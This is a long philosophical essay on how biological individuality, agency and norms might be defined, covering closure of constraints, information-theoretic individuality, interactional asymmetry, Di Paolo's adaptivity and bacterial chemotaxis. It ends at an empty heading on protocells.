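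### Gas leaks and rivers

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) raises what he calls a liberality objection to the theory that a trait's biological function depends on how it contributes to an organized system and so to its own persistence. He objects that too many things qualify, including simple systems that nobody regards as alive. For example, a gas leak in a laboratory could persist by knocking out any scientist who comes to seal it, yet the leak does not seem to be a self-maintaining individual. Garson examines three ways defenders of the theory have tried to escape the objection and argues that all of them fail.

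The stricter definition of closure appears to exclude the leak. The crack in the pipe constrains the flow of gas, but it is a single constraint, and closure requires several. The gas also does not produce the crack; it only prevents anyone from repairing it.

Relying on this difference between producing something and preventing its loss would be risky, because much of what keeps an organism going is prevention. Skin keeps out infection, for instance, and a cell's membrane stops its enzymes from drifting away. Not counting prevention would leave out many of the dependencies in a real organism. But if prevention counts, only the number of constraints involved rules out the leak, and a more elaborate accident could have more of them.

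A river poses a similar problem without any contrived accident. Its bed channels the water, which in turn cuts the bed. If we treat the bed as a single constraint that shapes itself, it doesn't meet the definition. But we could also divide it into bends. Each bend directs the current against the next, and in some rivers erosion also spreads upstream, so whether the river meets the definition depends on how finely we describe it.

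Defenders of closure have a better answer to cases that arise inside an organism. A panic disorder can sustain itself, because each attack leaves the person more anxious and more likely to have another. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints, so a loop that belongs to a person's body cannot be a closed system of its own. This answer does not apply to flames and hurricanes, which are not parts of organisms. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely" but acknowledge that there is still controversy over simpler forms of self-determination in systems like these, which form and persist through a flow of energy.

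*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* defends closure differently, by treating it as a deliberately general model rather than a definition. On this view, we should judge closure by whether it helps biologists build more specific models and design experiments. One group has used it to study breast tissue, by listing the constraints on cells in a three-dimensional culture, such as nutrients and mechanical forces, and altering them to find out what each contributes. This work would be no less useful if a few odd cases also fit the model.

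This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it creates a problem for the individuality condition. If a cell's boundary is the one a useful model assigns, then the modeller has given the cell its identity. To satisfy Jonas, closure has to be a fact about the cell that a model can describe correctly or incorrectly.

Montévil and Mossio's position allows for such a fact, though they admit that nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. In practice they ascribe closure to the largest closed set in the available description, which may change as biologists learn more. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a diagram of closure only identifies candidate roles. Testing whether a real organism fills those roles requires experiments that intervene on its parts and follow the effects over time.

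### Finding individuals by prediction

Tracing dependencies requires knowing a lot about how a system works. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014 preprint, published 2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted a procedure that would require very little such knowledge. They imagine visitors to another planet who have to identify its living things without knowing what kind of life to expect.

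The visitors would measure many quantities over time, such as chemical concentrations or the numbers of different cells. They would then group the measurements in different ways and look for groups whose past carries information about their future. A group counts as a candidate individual, rather than a spurious collection, only if it maintains this connection.

The measure is mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced to study communication. If S is the state of a system now and R is its state later, then

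I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S,R)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits, and H(S,R) is the uncertainty about both states together. For a system that is equally likely to be on or off, H(S) and H(R) are each 1 bit. If the system never changes state, S determines R, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. If its later state does not depend on its present one, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If it keeps its state nine times out of ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

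The approach makes individuality a matter of degree and allows individuals to contain other individuals. Krakauer and colleagues see this as an advantage, since biologists already accept that organelles exist within cells and that a blood cell acts more independently than a neuron. The approach can also include viruses, which have a persistent identity although they depend on a host cell's machinery to reproduce.

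But a high score alone does not show that a system is an individual in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. Across a large collection of rocks, a rock's shape today predicts its shape tomorrow almost perfectly, though no rock does anything to bring this about. Mutual information alone also cannot determine where an individual ends. Two unconnected systems that each score 0.53 bits score 1.06 bits when treated as one. This is the same problem as with the two separate loops, and solving it requires a further test of whether the parts belong together.

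One such test is to interfere with a part and see what else changes. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) builds this test into a related measure for cellular automata, grid worlds such as the Game of Life. It replaces Shannon's entropy with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that can generate a given pattern. Two identical patterns are hard to tell apart by algorithmic information alone, because a description of one also describes the other. Disturbing one makes them distinguishable, because it changes that pattern's future but not the other's. Such an intervention reveals dependence as well as correlation, which brings the informational approach closer to the other two.

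### An ant colony

In a typical ant colony, foragers bring in food, nurses feed the queen and the larvae, and the queen lays the eggs that become new foragers and nurses. Each activity depends on the others and would gradually stop without them. The colony is therefore an individual by the repaired version of the 2009 criterion, although its members are not physically joined.

The criterion gives a stranger result for a single worker ant. She depends on the colony for food, but the colony does not depend on her, because it would carry on without her, so she falls outside the network. The same is true of every other worker, yet the colony could not carry on with no workers at all. We can avoid this result by treating foraging as one process that many ants carry out, but the definition does not require this.

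Montévil and Mossio give a reason for this grouping when they discuss the cells of a body. A single cell usually has a negligible effect on the whole, and a blood vessel requires many cells, so tissues and organs act as constraints on the body's processes while individual cells do not. A cell can therefore be a closed system inside a larger closed system. By the same reasoning, a worker ant would be an individual within an individual.

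This approach does not work for the queen, at least in a colony that has only one, because her contribution is far from negligible and she and the colony depend on each other. For cases of mutual dependence, such as symbiosis, Montévil and Mossio propose measuring a "tendency to closure". The investigator counts the dependencies inside a small volume of space and then enlarges the volume. The count should climb quickly until the volume takes in a whole organism and then level off. The queen's body would probably stand out clearly on this measure, although the investigator needs a rough idea of where she is before starting.

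Montévil and Mossio are less certain about the colony itself. They suggest that a human group of hunters and cooks does not form one closed system, because the hunters' contribution reaches the others only through further steps such as cooking. Food that ant foragers collect also passes through other ants before it reaches the larvae, so by the same reasoning the colony may not form one either. Montévil and Mossio say that such cases need a more detailed description than theirs.

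For Krakauer and colleagues, an ant and its colony can both be individuals to some degree, because the past of each predicts its own future. However, an investigator who relied on prediction could mistake two colonies in the same field for one individual, because both would respond to the weather and their activity would rise and fall together. Removing the foragers from one nest would show that the other colony does not depend on them.

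Barandiaran and colleagues allow autonomous organizations to share some of their material, so they can accept individuals within individuals. But this complicates any claim that an ant acts by its own norms. A worker that dies defending the nest has failed to keep herself alive and may have helped the colony survive, so whether she succeeded depends on which organization sets the norms, her own or the colony's.

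## What makes the agent, not the environment, the source of an action

An ant can walk across a leaf or be blown across it by the wind. It is an individual in both cases, but it acts only when it walks. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde intend their second condition for agency, interactional asymmetry, to capture this difference.

The condition is hard to state because an agent and its environment affect each other. A cell that takes up sugar also lowers the sugar level around it, and an ant's feet push on the leaf while the leaf pushes back. Barandiaran and colleagues look for something in this exchange that belongs only to the agent. They consider two ways of saying that an agent causes its own actions, find a counterexample to each, and settle for a notion weaker than causation.

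### The gliding bird and the diver

Perhaps an agent is the source of an action because it supplies the power. Kauffman, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno all favour some version of this idea. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane against their natural flow uses its own chemical energy, whereas a cell that bursts because water floods into it uses none. The energetic reading correctly classes the pumping, but not the bursting, as the cell's action, and biologists can measure energy.

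The amount of energy an agent supplies cannot explain why an action is its own. A gliding bird gets far more energy from the wind than it supplies itself, yet flying towards a target with only slight movements of its wings is still the bird's action. One could reply that these movements use some of the bird's energy and cause it to reach the target. Barandiaran and colleagues agree, but they point out that this reply relies on a notion of cause other than the amount of energy supplied.

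An agent may also be the source of an action because its changes come before the environment's. Researchers can record both over time and use statistics to find out whether the agent's changes tend to precede and predict the environment's, or the reverse. Many of these methods assume that the statistical pattern stays the same throughout the recording and that effects are roughly proportional to their causes, but living systems often violate both assumptions.

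Barandiaran and colleagues also compare diving off a cliff into the sea with falling off it. Gravity, air resistance and wind dominate both descents. The two differ physically for only a split second, so researchers would probably need a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls to detect the difference statistically.

This objection is weaker than the one about the bird, because it concerns a shortage of data. With thousands of recordings, researchers might well find a burst of muscle activity that precedes dives but not falls. But a single dive is an action even if nobody repeats it, so a statistical pattern can at best be evidence of an action.

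### Changing the terms of the exchange

The bird and the diver both change the conditions under which outside forces act on them. The bird tilts a wing, and the same wind takes it somewhere else. The diver pushes off, and free fall replaces standing on solid ground. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation and express it in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

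S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. F and G are the rules that determine their rates of change, dS/dt and dE/dt. The agent and environment are coupled, meaning that each rule depends on both states. Q is the set of conditions under which the coupling takes place, such as the ground under the diver's feet. The agent changes p, a part of Q, by Δp. H is the rule by which the agent's state produces this change over the interval T.

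The first two equations have the same form, so we could swap the agent and the environment without changing the mathematics. But the third equation has no counterpart in which the environment's state changes p.

Suppose a cell takes in a nutrient at the rate k(E − S), where E is the concentration outside the cell, S is the concentration inside, and k measures how easily the nutrient crosses the membrane. If E = 10, S = 4 and k = 0.1, the cell takes in 0.6 units per step. If S then falls to 2, intake rises to 0.8 because the gap between the concentrations has widened. This is ordinary coupling, and it would happen to any porous bag. But suppose low S also makes the cell double k, perhaps by adding transport proteins to its membrane. When S is back at 4, the cell takes in 1.2 units per step. Since the concentrations are the same as in the first case, the increase comes entirely from the cell's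 change to k.

The result of modulation depends on the rest of Q. The leg movements that start a dive at the edge of a cliff would produce only a hop in a field. Modulation need not be continuous, and in extreme cases an agent may only be able to break off a coupling. The environment can change p by accident, but Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent changes it systematically and repeatedly.

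Many things that are not agents also fit the third equation. When the pressure in a pressure cooker gets too high, a valve opens and steam escapes faster, so the cooker's state reliably changes its exchange with the kitchen. The definition of agency still excludes the pressure cooker, which fails the other two conditions, but the example shows that a simple mechanism is enough for modulation.

### When the parameter becomes a variable

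The cell example depends on treating k as a condition of the exchange. A modeller could just as well treat k as a third variable that changes at its own rate:

dk/dt = r(h(S) − k)

Here h(S) is the value k moves towards, which is 0.2 when S is low and 0.1 otherwise, and r determines how quickly k gets there. If we count k as part of the cell's state, the first two equations describe everything that happens, leaving nothing for the third to describe. The asymmetry disappears, even though the cell behaves as before.

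Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, find the same symmetry in a common model that represents the agent and its environment as two Moore machines, devices whose output depends only on their current state. Each machine's output is the other's input, and nothing in the formalism distinguishes the agent from the environment.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this difficulty and reply that some constraints are non-holonomic, which means roughly that they cannot be reduced to an equation between positions. The edge of a cliff is an example, because the ground stops the diver's feet from going down but not from going up. Such constraints are awkward to rewrite as variables. However, a modeller could still add a variable for whether the diver is touching the ground, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not explain why a change in such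 a constraint should belong to the agent. In their conclusion, they concede that the choice between parameter and variable is often the modeller's, and they call for a more principled account.

Comparing timescales helps somewhat. A transport protein stays the same while a nutrient molecule passes through it, even if the number of proteins changes over the next hour. During one crossing, then, k is a condition of the exchange, however the modeller writes it. But the environment can also change k, since molecules generally cross a membrane faster in warm broth than in cold.

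### Measuring independence from data

Statistical measures might reduce the modeller's influence by relying on recorded behaviour. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, adapts the economist Clive Granger's technique for testing whether one series of measurements helps predict another. Seth's measure is how much adding a system's own past improves a prediction of its future based on the past of some external variables. A greater improvement counts as greater autonomy. Seth applies the measure to sample data and to a simulation of predators and prey.

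*Autonomy* (2008) proposes a similar measure based on mutual information, the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues use to look for individuals. The measure is how much information a system's present state carries about its next state once we know the environment's history. A system that only copies its surroundings scores zero, because the environment's history already determines its next state.

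According to the article, this works well when the system cannot influence its environment. An agent does influence its environment, which can distort the result. For example, if a system switches a lamp on or off to match its own state, the lamp's history reveals that state, so the state itself adds no further information. The system scores zero even though it completely controls the lamp.

Summarizing this work in *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. This raises the same problem that rocks posed for Krakauer and colleagues. A large stone outdoors would have some autonomy on either measure, because its past temperature and the recent weather together predict its temperature better than the recent weather alone. A gliding bird that responds to every gust might well have less autonomy than the stone.

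Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that these measures could still supplement the idea of modulation. They also require an agent to act as a whole and not through one isolated part. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) is relevant to this requirement because it adds a measure of how far a process both depends on its underlying causes and is autonomous from them. But a process could score well on that measure without benefiting the system.

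### Tying asymmetry to norms

Barandiaran and colleagues expect that a better account of asymmetry will have to connect it with norms, and the cell example shows why this is promising. The cell raises k when it is short of nutrient, and the increase relieves the shortage. Warm broth raises k whether or not the cell needs more nutrient. This difference remains if we write k as a variable, because k still rises in response to the shortage and helps to end it.

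The full 2009 definition already makes this connection, since it requires the change in coupling to help maintain some of the agent's own processes. This makes it stricter than the three equations. The drawback is that asymmetry and normativity are no longer separate tests. The Parkinson's tremor, for example, would fail both if asymmetry required the movement to serve a norm.

*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) applies the definition to a simulated robot to examine how the two conditions interact. Egbert argues that certain self-maintaining patterns of sensing and movement in the simulation are individuals, and that they adapt to changes in ways that benefit their own viability. On this approach, we need to know what would count as success for something to decide whether it is the source of its action.

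### An asymmetry inside the system

Ohmura and colleagues place the asymmetry between two levels within the system. The lower level consists of continuous quantities, such as the states of neurons and the strengths of their connections, and includes the body and the environment. These quantities determine certain functions, much as connection strengths determine what a neural network computes. The upper level contains a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation for the functions to satisfy. Feedback then adjusts the lower level to reduce any error.

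Suppose function X doubles a number, function Y adds 1, and the sequence requires that their order make no difference. Starting from 3, adding first gives 8 and doubling first gives 7, so the error is 1. The lower level can remove the error by changing Y so that it adds 0. If the sequence then changes and requires X and Y to give the same result, a new error of 3 appears without any further change at the lower level, because X turns 3 into 6 while Y leaves it at 3. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that governs the sequence with the "I" that initiates an act.

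In the model, the sequence affects the lower level but is not controlled by it. This one-way influence is a more robust asymmetry than the one between parameters and variables, because it does not depend on what we call the two things. But a heating timer has it too. The timer changes the thermostat's target at six every morning, which changes the room's temperature, and the room never affects the timer. Ohmura and colleagues want the "I" to draw on past and present experience, which a timer does not do. If the "I" does so, however, the lower level influences the sequence at least indirectly, and the influence is no longer one-way.

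Ohmura and colleagues' proposal also fits poorly with the 2009 account, whose three conditions they claim to satisfy. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem that regulates the rest of a system by its own fixed norm acts as an external constraint on that system. An upper level that followed its own law regardless of the lower level would closely resemble such a subsystem. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet fully clear how a system would determine meaningful goals internally.

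### Agency relative to a frame

If repairs keep running into trouble, perhaps the verdict really does depend on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend this view for agency in general. Nearly all of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. They divide the 2009 account into four properties and argue that each depends on a prior commitment:

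- **Boundary.** A person using a stick might include the stick or not, depending on the activity.
- **Source of action.** One method looks for agents in a causal model, a description of which variables influence which. Whether it finds one can depend on the variables in the model.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim.
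- **Adaptivity.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call this set of four commitments a reference frame. They describe the commitments as arbitrary and conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame.

Abel and colleagues' point about the source of action closely matches what Barandiaran and colleagues had already conceded about parameters and variables. The broader conclusion is less secure. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Two plausible frames can also disagree about some cases without the choice between them being arbitrary. In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but there are exact rules for converting between frames, and some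 quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have not yet given such rules for agency. In the cell example, any adequate description should preserve the fact that a nutrient shortage increases k, which raises intake.

They also treat an agent as an input-output system, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues hold that behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency and that we have to examine how the system is organized. Two devices could respond identically to every input even if only one maintains its own parts. The broken thermostat example therefore has little bearing on a definition based on the system's organization. The argument about boundaries is harder to dismiss, because an observer still has to choose which processes to list.

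### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that an organism's goal-directed behaviour is directed by a larger structure that encloses the organism, which they call a field, rather than from within. They describe such behaviour as persistent, because the organism returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic, because it can find that course from different starting points. They argue that both features require guidance from the field.

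A dung beetle with a ball of dung needs to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It uses polarized light from the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile. Their nerves and muscles still worked, but they lacked the information about direction that they normally got from the light.

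On this view even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom. Agency requires more than goal-directedness, and it depends on how much of the control lies inside the system. A swimmer whom a rip current drags out to sea and a swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children both move away from the shore, but the control lies inside only the second, whose desire for quiet directs the movement. Babcock and McShea allow for degrees of agency and attribute a little to hurricanes, because a hurricane's rotation directs the formation of its eye.

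They also conclude that a bacterium has more agency when it wanders aimlessly than when it follows a food gradient, because the gradient partly controls its movement. They accept that the wandering bacterium will starve, and argue that organisms thrive by giving up some of their agency. For Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, a bacterium that follows a gradient to feed itself is a model case of agency.

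The gradient supplies the direction. Barandiaran and colleagues note that *E. coli* senses only whether a concentration rises or falls, not its own movement through space. But the gradient can guide only a cell that responds to it, and a dead cell would merely drift. If the cell's response depends on its metabolism, a change in metabolism can also end the attraction while the gradient stays the same. Babcock and McShea adopt the view that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. By that standard, the cell has some control over whether the gradient guides it, and modulation describes this control.

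### What action does for the individual

None of these proposals can determine where an agent ends. The three equations start with S and E already separate, and *Autonomy* starts from the distinction between system and environment. Ohmura and colleagues treat that distinction as a prerequisite for explaining how an act begins, and Babcock and McShea need it to tell internal control from external control. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this limit and describe individuality as a precondition for their other two conditions.

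Once there is an individual, however, its actions help to maintain it. *Pregnant Agencies* (Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher, 2020) explains this by two opposing needs. An organism has to let in matter and energy to produce itself, and it has to keep some things out to remain distinct from its surroundings. It would dissipate if it were completely open, and die from lack of materials if it were completely closed. The organism survives by regulating what it lets in as conditions change, so its asymmetrical exchange with the environment is part of what keeps it a separate thing.

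They write about pregnancy and regard both mother and fetus as agents. Each is part of the other's environment, and each can modulate the relation between them. The asymmetry between agent and environment therefore cannot mean that only one side ever modulates the relation.

Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether parts of the environment that regularly depend on an agent should count as parts of the agent. A beaver needs the pond behind its dam, and the dam would fall apart without the beaver's repairs. If mutual dependence makes something part of an individual, the dam may belong to the beaver's organization. Repairing it would then be more like healing a wound than acting on the environment.

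## How staying alive sets standards of success and failure

A beaver's repair of its dam can go well or badly. A farmer who wants the valley drained would call a sound repair a failure, so whether the repair succeeds depends on whose standard applies. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's third condition for agency, normativity, requires the standard to come from the beaver. They argue that this standard arises because a living thing has to keep doing certain things to exist.

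### From need to norm

The idea goes back to Hans Jonas, who contrasted organisms with inert matter. A stone persists if nothing happens to it, but an organism lasts only through "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all", as Jonas wrote in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote. He concluded that continuing to exist is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

Barandiaran and colleagues build an argument on this that has roughly five steps:

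1. A living system exists only while its processes keep running, and each of them would run down without the others.
2. To keep running, the processes have to occur in particular ways and under particular conditions, such as a sufficient supply of sugar.
3. Some states and surroundings therefore help the system to continue, and others hinder it.
4. Those that help are good for the system, and those that hinder are bad for it.
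5. There is therefore something that the system ought to do, and it fails if it does not do it.

A chemist could check the first three steps in a laboratory. The fourth introduces value, and by the fifth "must, in order to continue" has become "ought". Philosophers since Hume have been suspicious of this kind of step, because statements about what something must do to continue can be made about many things. A puddle must stay out of the sun to remain a puddle, yet evaporation isn't bad for it. A traveller must leave by nine to catch her train, but she ought to leave by nine only if she has a reason to catch it. The argument needs something in the organism that corresponds to the traveller's reason.

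Defenders point out that nobody outside the organism chose its conditions of survival. A bacterium's enzymes determine which sugars it can live on, whatever a biologist thinks. This is a good answer to the objection that observers project the norm onto the bacterium. But the temperature at which a puddle boils away doesn't depend on an observer either, so independence from observers isn't enough to make a condition a norm.

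Jonas's contrast better distinguishes the bacterium from the puddle. A puddle does nothing to remain a puddle, whereas a bacterium's activity produces the conditions that allow that activity to continue. This gives us a reason to single out continued existence from the many effects of the bacterium's processes. The contrast is less helpful for distinguishing the bacterium from a candle flame, which also keeps itself going.

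A dying cell obeys the laws of physics as exactly as a thriving one, so Barandiaran and colleagues base norms on contingent conditions instead. These conditions both allow and require a system to distinguish between the possible outcomes of its interactions with the environment. A sceptic can still deny that the dying cell is failing at anything, but this requirement is promising because neither the puddle nor the flame seems to meet it. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) similarly equate basic biological normativity with the capacity to distinguish and regulate flows of matter and energy according to how well or badly they serve the organism's survival.

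The "ought" in step 5 is also modest. For simple systems, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably to mean a condition that a process must achieve, so a bacterium can fail to meet a norm without being to blame. Read this way, step 4 is a proposal about what "good for" means in the simplest cases, not a consequence of step 3. The proposal is reasonable, but we have to judge it by how well it distinguishes systems that have norms from systems that do not.

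### Robust and adaptive systems

By the early 2000s, Varela had come to believe that self-production gives an organism purposes. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) objected that self-production alone cannot do this, because a system either produces itself or does not. A self-producing system may be robust, able to absorb a range of disturbances, without doing anything about them.

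Di Paolo's remedy was to add adaptivity, and Kiverstein and colleagues quote his full definition. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When its state is close enough to the limit of viability, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away, and acts on the difference. This slows or reverses the dangerous tendencies, so that its state does not reach the limit while still heading outwards. The qualification "in some circumstances" is needed because an adaptive system can still meet a disturbance too large for it.

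A one-variable example shows what this adds. Suppose two cells each hold 10 units of stored energy, use 1 unit per step, and die when the store reaches 0. Food becomes scarce and each cell takes in 0.5 units per step, so both stores shrink by 0.5 per step. The robust cell carries on as before. The adaptive cell does too, except that if its store is below 5 and has just fallen, it raises its intake by 0.2 units per step, and it returns to its ordinary intake once the store is back at 5.

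| Step | Robust cell's store | Adaptive cell's store | Adaptive cell's intake during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 14 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0 (dead) | 4.8 | 1.1 |

The cells are indistinguishable for the first eleven steps. They have the same needs and the same limit, and both would have survived if the shortage had ended at step 11. But only the adaptive cell responds to the fall in its store. Its store then stays between 4.1 and 5 units for as long as the cell can find the extra food. In another passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Di Paolo describes an adaptive action as having phases. Here the phases are the detection of the fall, the rise in intake, the turn at step 14, and the return to ordinary intake.

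The example also shows that adaptivity needs a margin, because a cell with only half a unit in store would die before its rule could help it. Barandiaran and colleagues say more generally that regulation requires some distance between a disturbance and its consequences. They cite ion pumping as one of the simplest real cases, in which a cell keeps its internal concentrations within safe bounds by controlling what crosses its membrane.

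Adaptivity is easy to build, however. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their charging docks when their batteries run low, which is much the same rule as the adaptive cell's. But a vacuum cleaner does not cease to exist when its battery goes flat, so the rule does not keep it in existence. A flame can go out, but it does not respond when it is close to doing so. Di Paolo's account requires a precarious, self-producing system that also regulates itself in response to its own decline.

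A sceptic may ask how two facts can together create a norm when neither is a norm by itself. Part of the answer is that the combination makes a new kind of failure possible. A merely robust cell can only live or die, but an adaptive cell can also regulate badly. If it cut its intake whenever its energy store fell, it would be making a mistake even while it still had plenty of energy, and we could identify the mistake without referring to anyone's interests. We would still be measuring the mistake against survival, so the sceptic can ask again why survival should be the standard. But the standard now explains something about how the cell works, whereas the puddle's conditions of existence didn't explain anything about how the puddle works.

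López-Díaz and Gershenson use a stricter definition of agency. They describe maintaining viability as goal-directedness and reserve "agency" for systems that alter their coupling with the environment based on possible futures. The adaptive cell comes close to doing this, because a falling store is evidence that the store could run out. But the cell cannot prepare for a shortage that has not yet begun.

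### Sucrose as food

If a system responds to things according to their effect on its viability, those things can matter to it in different ways. Enactivists call this sense-making, and Evan Thompson's example is sucrose. The molecule is two simple sugars bonded together, but it is food only for an organism with the enzymes to break it down. Some strains of *E. coli* can live on sucrose and others cannot.

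This makes food a relation between a substance and an organism, but many such relations involve no meaning. Petrol is fuel only for an engine that can burn it, yet it means nothing to that engine. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore tie meaning to regulation. On their account, sucrose has meaning for a bacterium that is working to correct a departure from its own norm, because sucrose affects whether the correction succeeds. The departure can be an immediate threat to life or a system-wide imbalance whose correction prevents more direct threats later.

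Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish meaning from statistical information. The height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with the room's temperature and so carries information about it, but the temperature means nothing to the mercury. They argue that correlation becomes meaningful only through the history, dynamics and structure of a living system, which give the system needs.

In this argument, a bacterium makes sense of sucrose if its response to sucrose depends on what sucrose does for it. The term "sense-making" may suggest that the bacterium also understands sugar or is aware of it, but the argument does not support that. Experiments are needed to show whether bacteria meet even this requirement.

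### What attracts a bacterium

Julius Adler tested what attracts *E. coli* by dipping a fine tube of a chemical into a suspension of the bacteria and counting the cells that swam in. Besides the mismatch between what attracts the cells and what they can metabolize, he reported three further findings in 1969, which Egbert and colleagues list:

- Chemicals attracted the cells even when another chemical that they could metabolize was already present.
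- Chemicals with similar structures competed with one another as attractants, but chemicals with unrelated structures did not.
- Some mutants no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still metabolize them.

The competition suggests that similar molecules fit the same sensor, and the mutants suggest that a cell's sensors are separate from its digestive machinery.

These findings are awkward for an account of agency whose model case is a bacterium. Such a cell may still meet the 2009 definition as worded, because swimming up a sugar gradient usually helps to maintain the cell, whatever mechanism produces the swimming. But a sensory pathway that does not respond to metabolism looks very much like the kind of fixed subsystem that Barandiaran and colleagues treat as an external constraint. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity is even harder to meet, because Adler's bacterium detects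 whether a concentration is rising or falling, but not whether its own condition is improving or worsening.

We could instead say that a bacterium that swims towards a useless molecule has made a mistake, which would show that it has a norm after all. A natural explanation of the mistake is the sensor's evolutionary history. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) illustrates this approach, known as teleosemantics, with a frog that snaps at small black spots, a behaviour that evolved because such spots were often flies. On this explanation the standard comes from what helped the frog's ancestors, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues want it to come from the organism's present organization.

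They could reply that the bacterium's present need for food is enough to make the swim a mistake. But then the need sets the standard without guiding the behaviour, and the bacterium starts to resemble the kitten that its mother warms. A better reply is that metabolism influences swimming over longer periods, because it builds sensors and motors. On this reply, the bacterium regulates its swimming slowly, but it does not regulate a single run towards a useless molecule.

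Adler's findings also do not hold for all bacteria. Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin, whose work Egbert and colleagues review, obtained nearly the opposite results with *Azospirillum brasilense*.

| Test | *E. coli* (Adler) | *A. brasilense* (Alexandre and Zhulin) |
|---|---|---|
| Do chemicals that the cell cannot metabolize attract it? | Some do | Unusable analogues of its attractants do not |
| Does a chemical still attract the cell when another usable one is present? | Yes | No, for every attractant studied |
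| Do better foods attract it more? | Some chemicals that it metabolizes extensively do not attract it | Yes |

Metabolism also affects chemotaxis in *Pseudomonas putida* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*. Even in *E. coli*, researchers have found attraction to proline and succinate that depends on metabolism. Bacteria of the kind Barandiaran and colleagues need therefore exist, but *A. brasilense* is a safer example than *E. coli*, which seems to use both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent mechanisms.

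### A cell that its metabolism steers

Egbert and colleagues' 2010 model is an extreme case of metabolism influencing behavior, because the simulated cells have no sensors for anything outside them. Inside each cell, a catalyst uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself, producing waste. The catalyst also breaks down, so the cell needs a continuing supply of the energy source and raw material. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst, so a cell wanders when it is short of food and stays where it is when it has plenty.

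In most of the experiments, 100 cells containing very little catalyst started evenly spaced on a square 200 units wide. The researchers varied the surroundings.

| Surroundings | Result |
|---|---|
| One source of food, with a concentration of 1.0 at its centre | The cells gathered at the source |
| The same source, plus a second food at 0.5 everywhere | The cells mostly tumbled in place and did not gather |
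| Two foods in different corners; halfway through, a chemical that stops the cells from using one of them | The cells left that corner but still gathered in the other |
| Food everywhere; halfway through, a poison with a peak concentration of 5.0 | The cells moved away from the poison |
| A food on the right that is useless without a compound found in a strip on the left | Only cells that had visited the strip gathered at the food |
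| Two ingredients that increase in perpendicular directions, plus a poison | Over 50 runs, the cells gathered where the mixture best sustained their metabolism, not where either ingredient was most abundant |

The first four results match behaviour that biologists have observed in bacteria. The fifth bears most directly on sense-making, because the same food attracted some cells and not others, depending on what they had already absorbed. Egbert and colleagues conclude that biologists should not classify a chemical as an attractant or a repellent without considering the cell's state. They also imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell of this kind would respond correctly whether it met one compound or both, with no extra machinery, whereas a cell with dedicated sensors would have to evolve some.

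Egbert and colleagues chose the model's reaction rates by hand, partly to display the effects that interested them. The food never runs out and swimming uses no energy, so a simulated cell can keep searching however badly its metabolism is doing. The model also assumes that the membrane and motors already exist, although a living cell has to make both.

More importantly for the question of norms, the modellers chose to make the catalyst increase tumbling. Had they made it decrease tumbling, the cells would have stayed where they were starving and left wherever they were thriving. Metabolism would have influenced their movement just as much, but the cells would have died. Adaptivity therefore requires metabolism to influence behaviour in the right direction, and in a real cell we would want to know why it does.

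There is some evidence that such a link exists in nature. Fumarate, a product of a central metabolic cycle, acts directly on the switch of the flagellar motor in *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely. *E. coli* can also perform a kind of chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway. Egbert and colleagues suggest that fumarate might produce metabolism-based chemotaxis, but say this remains to be tested.

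### Protocells and droplets

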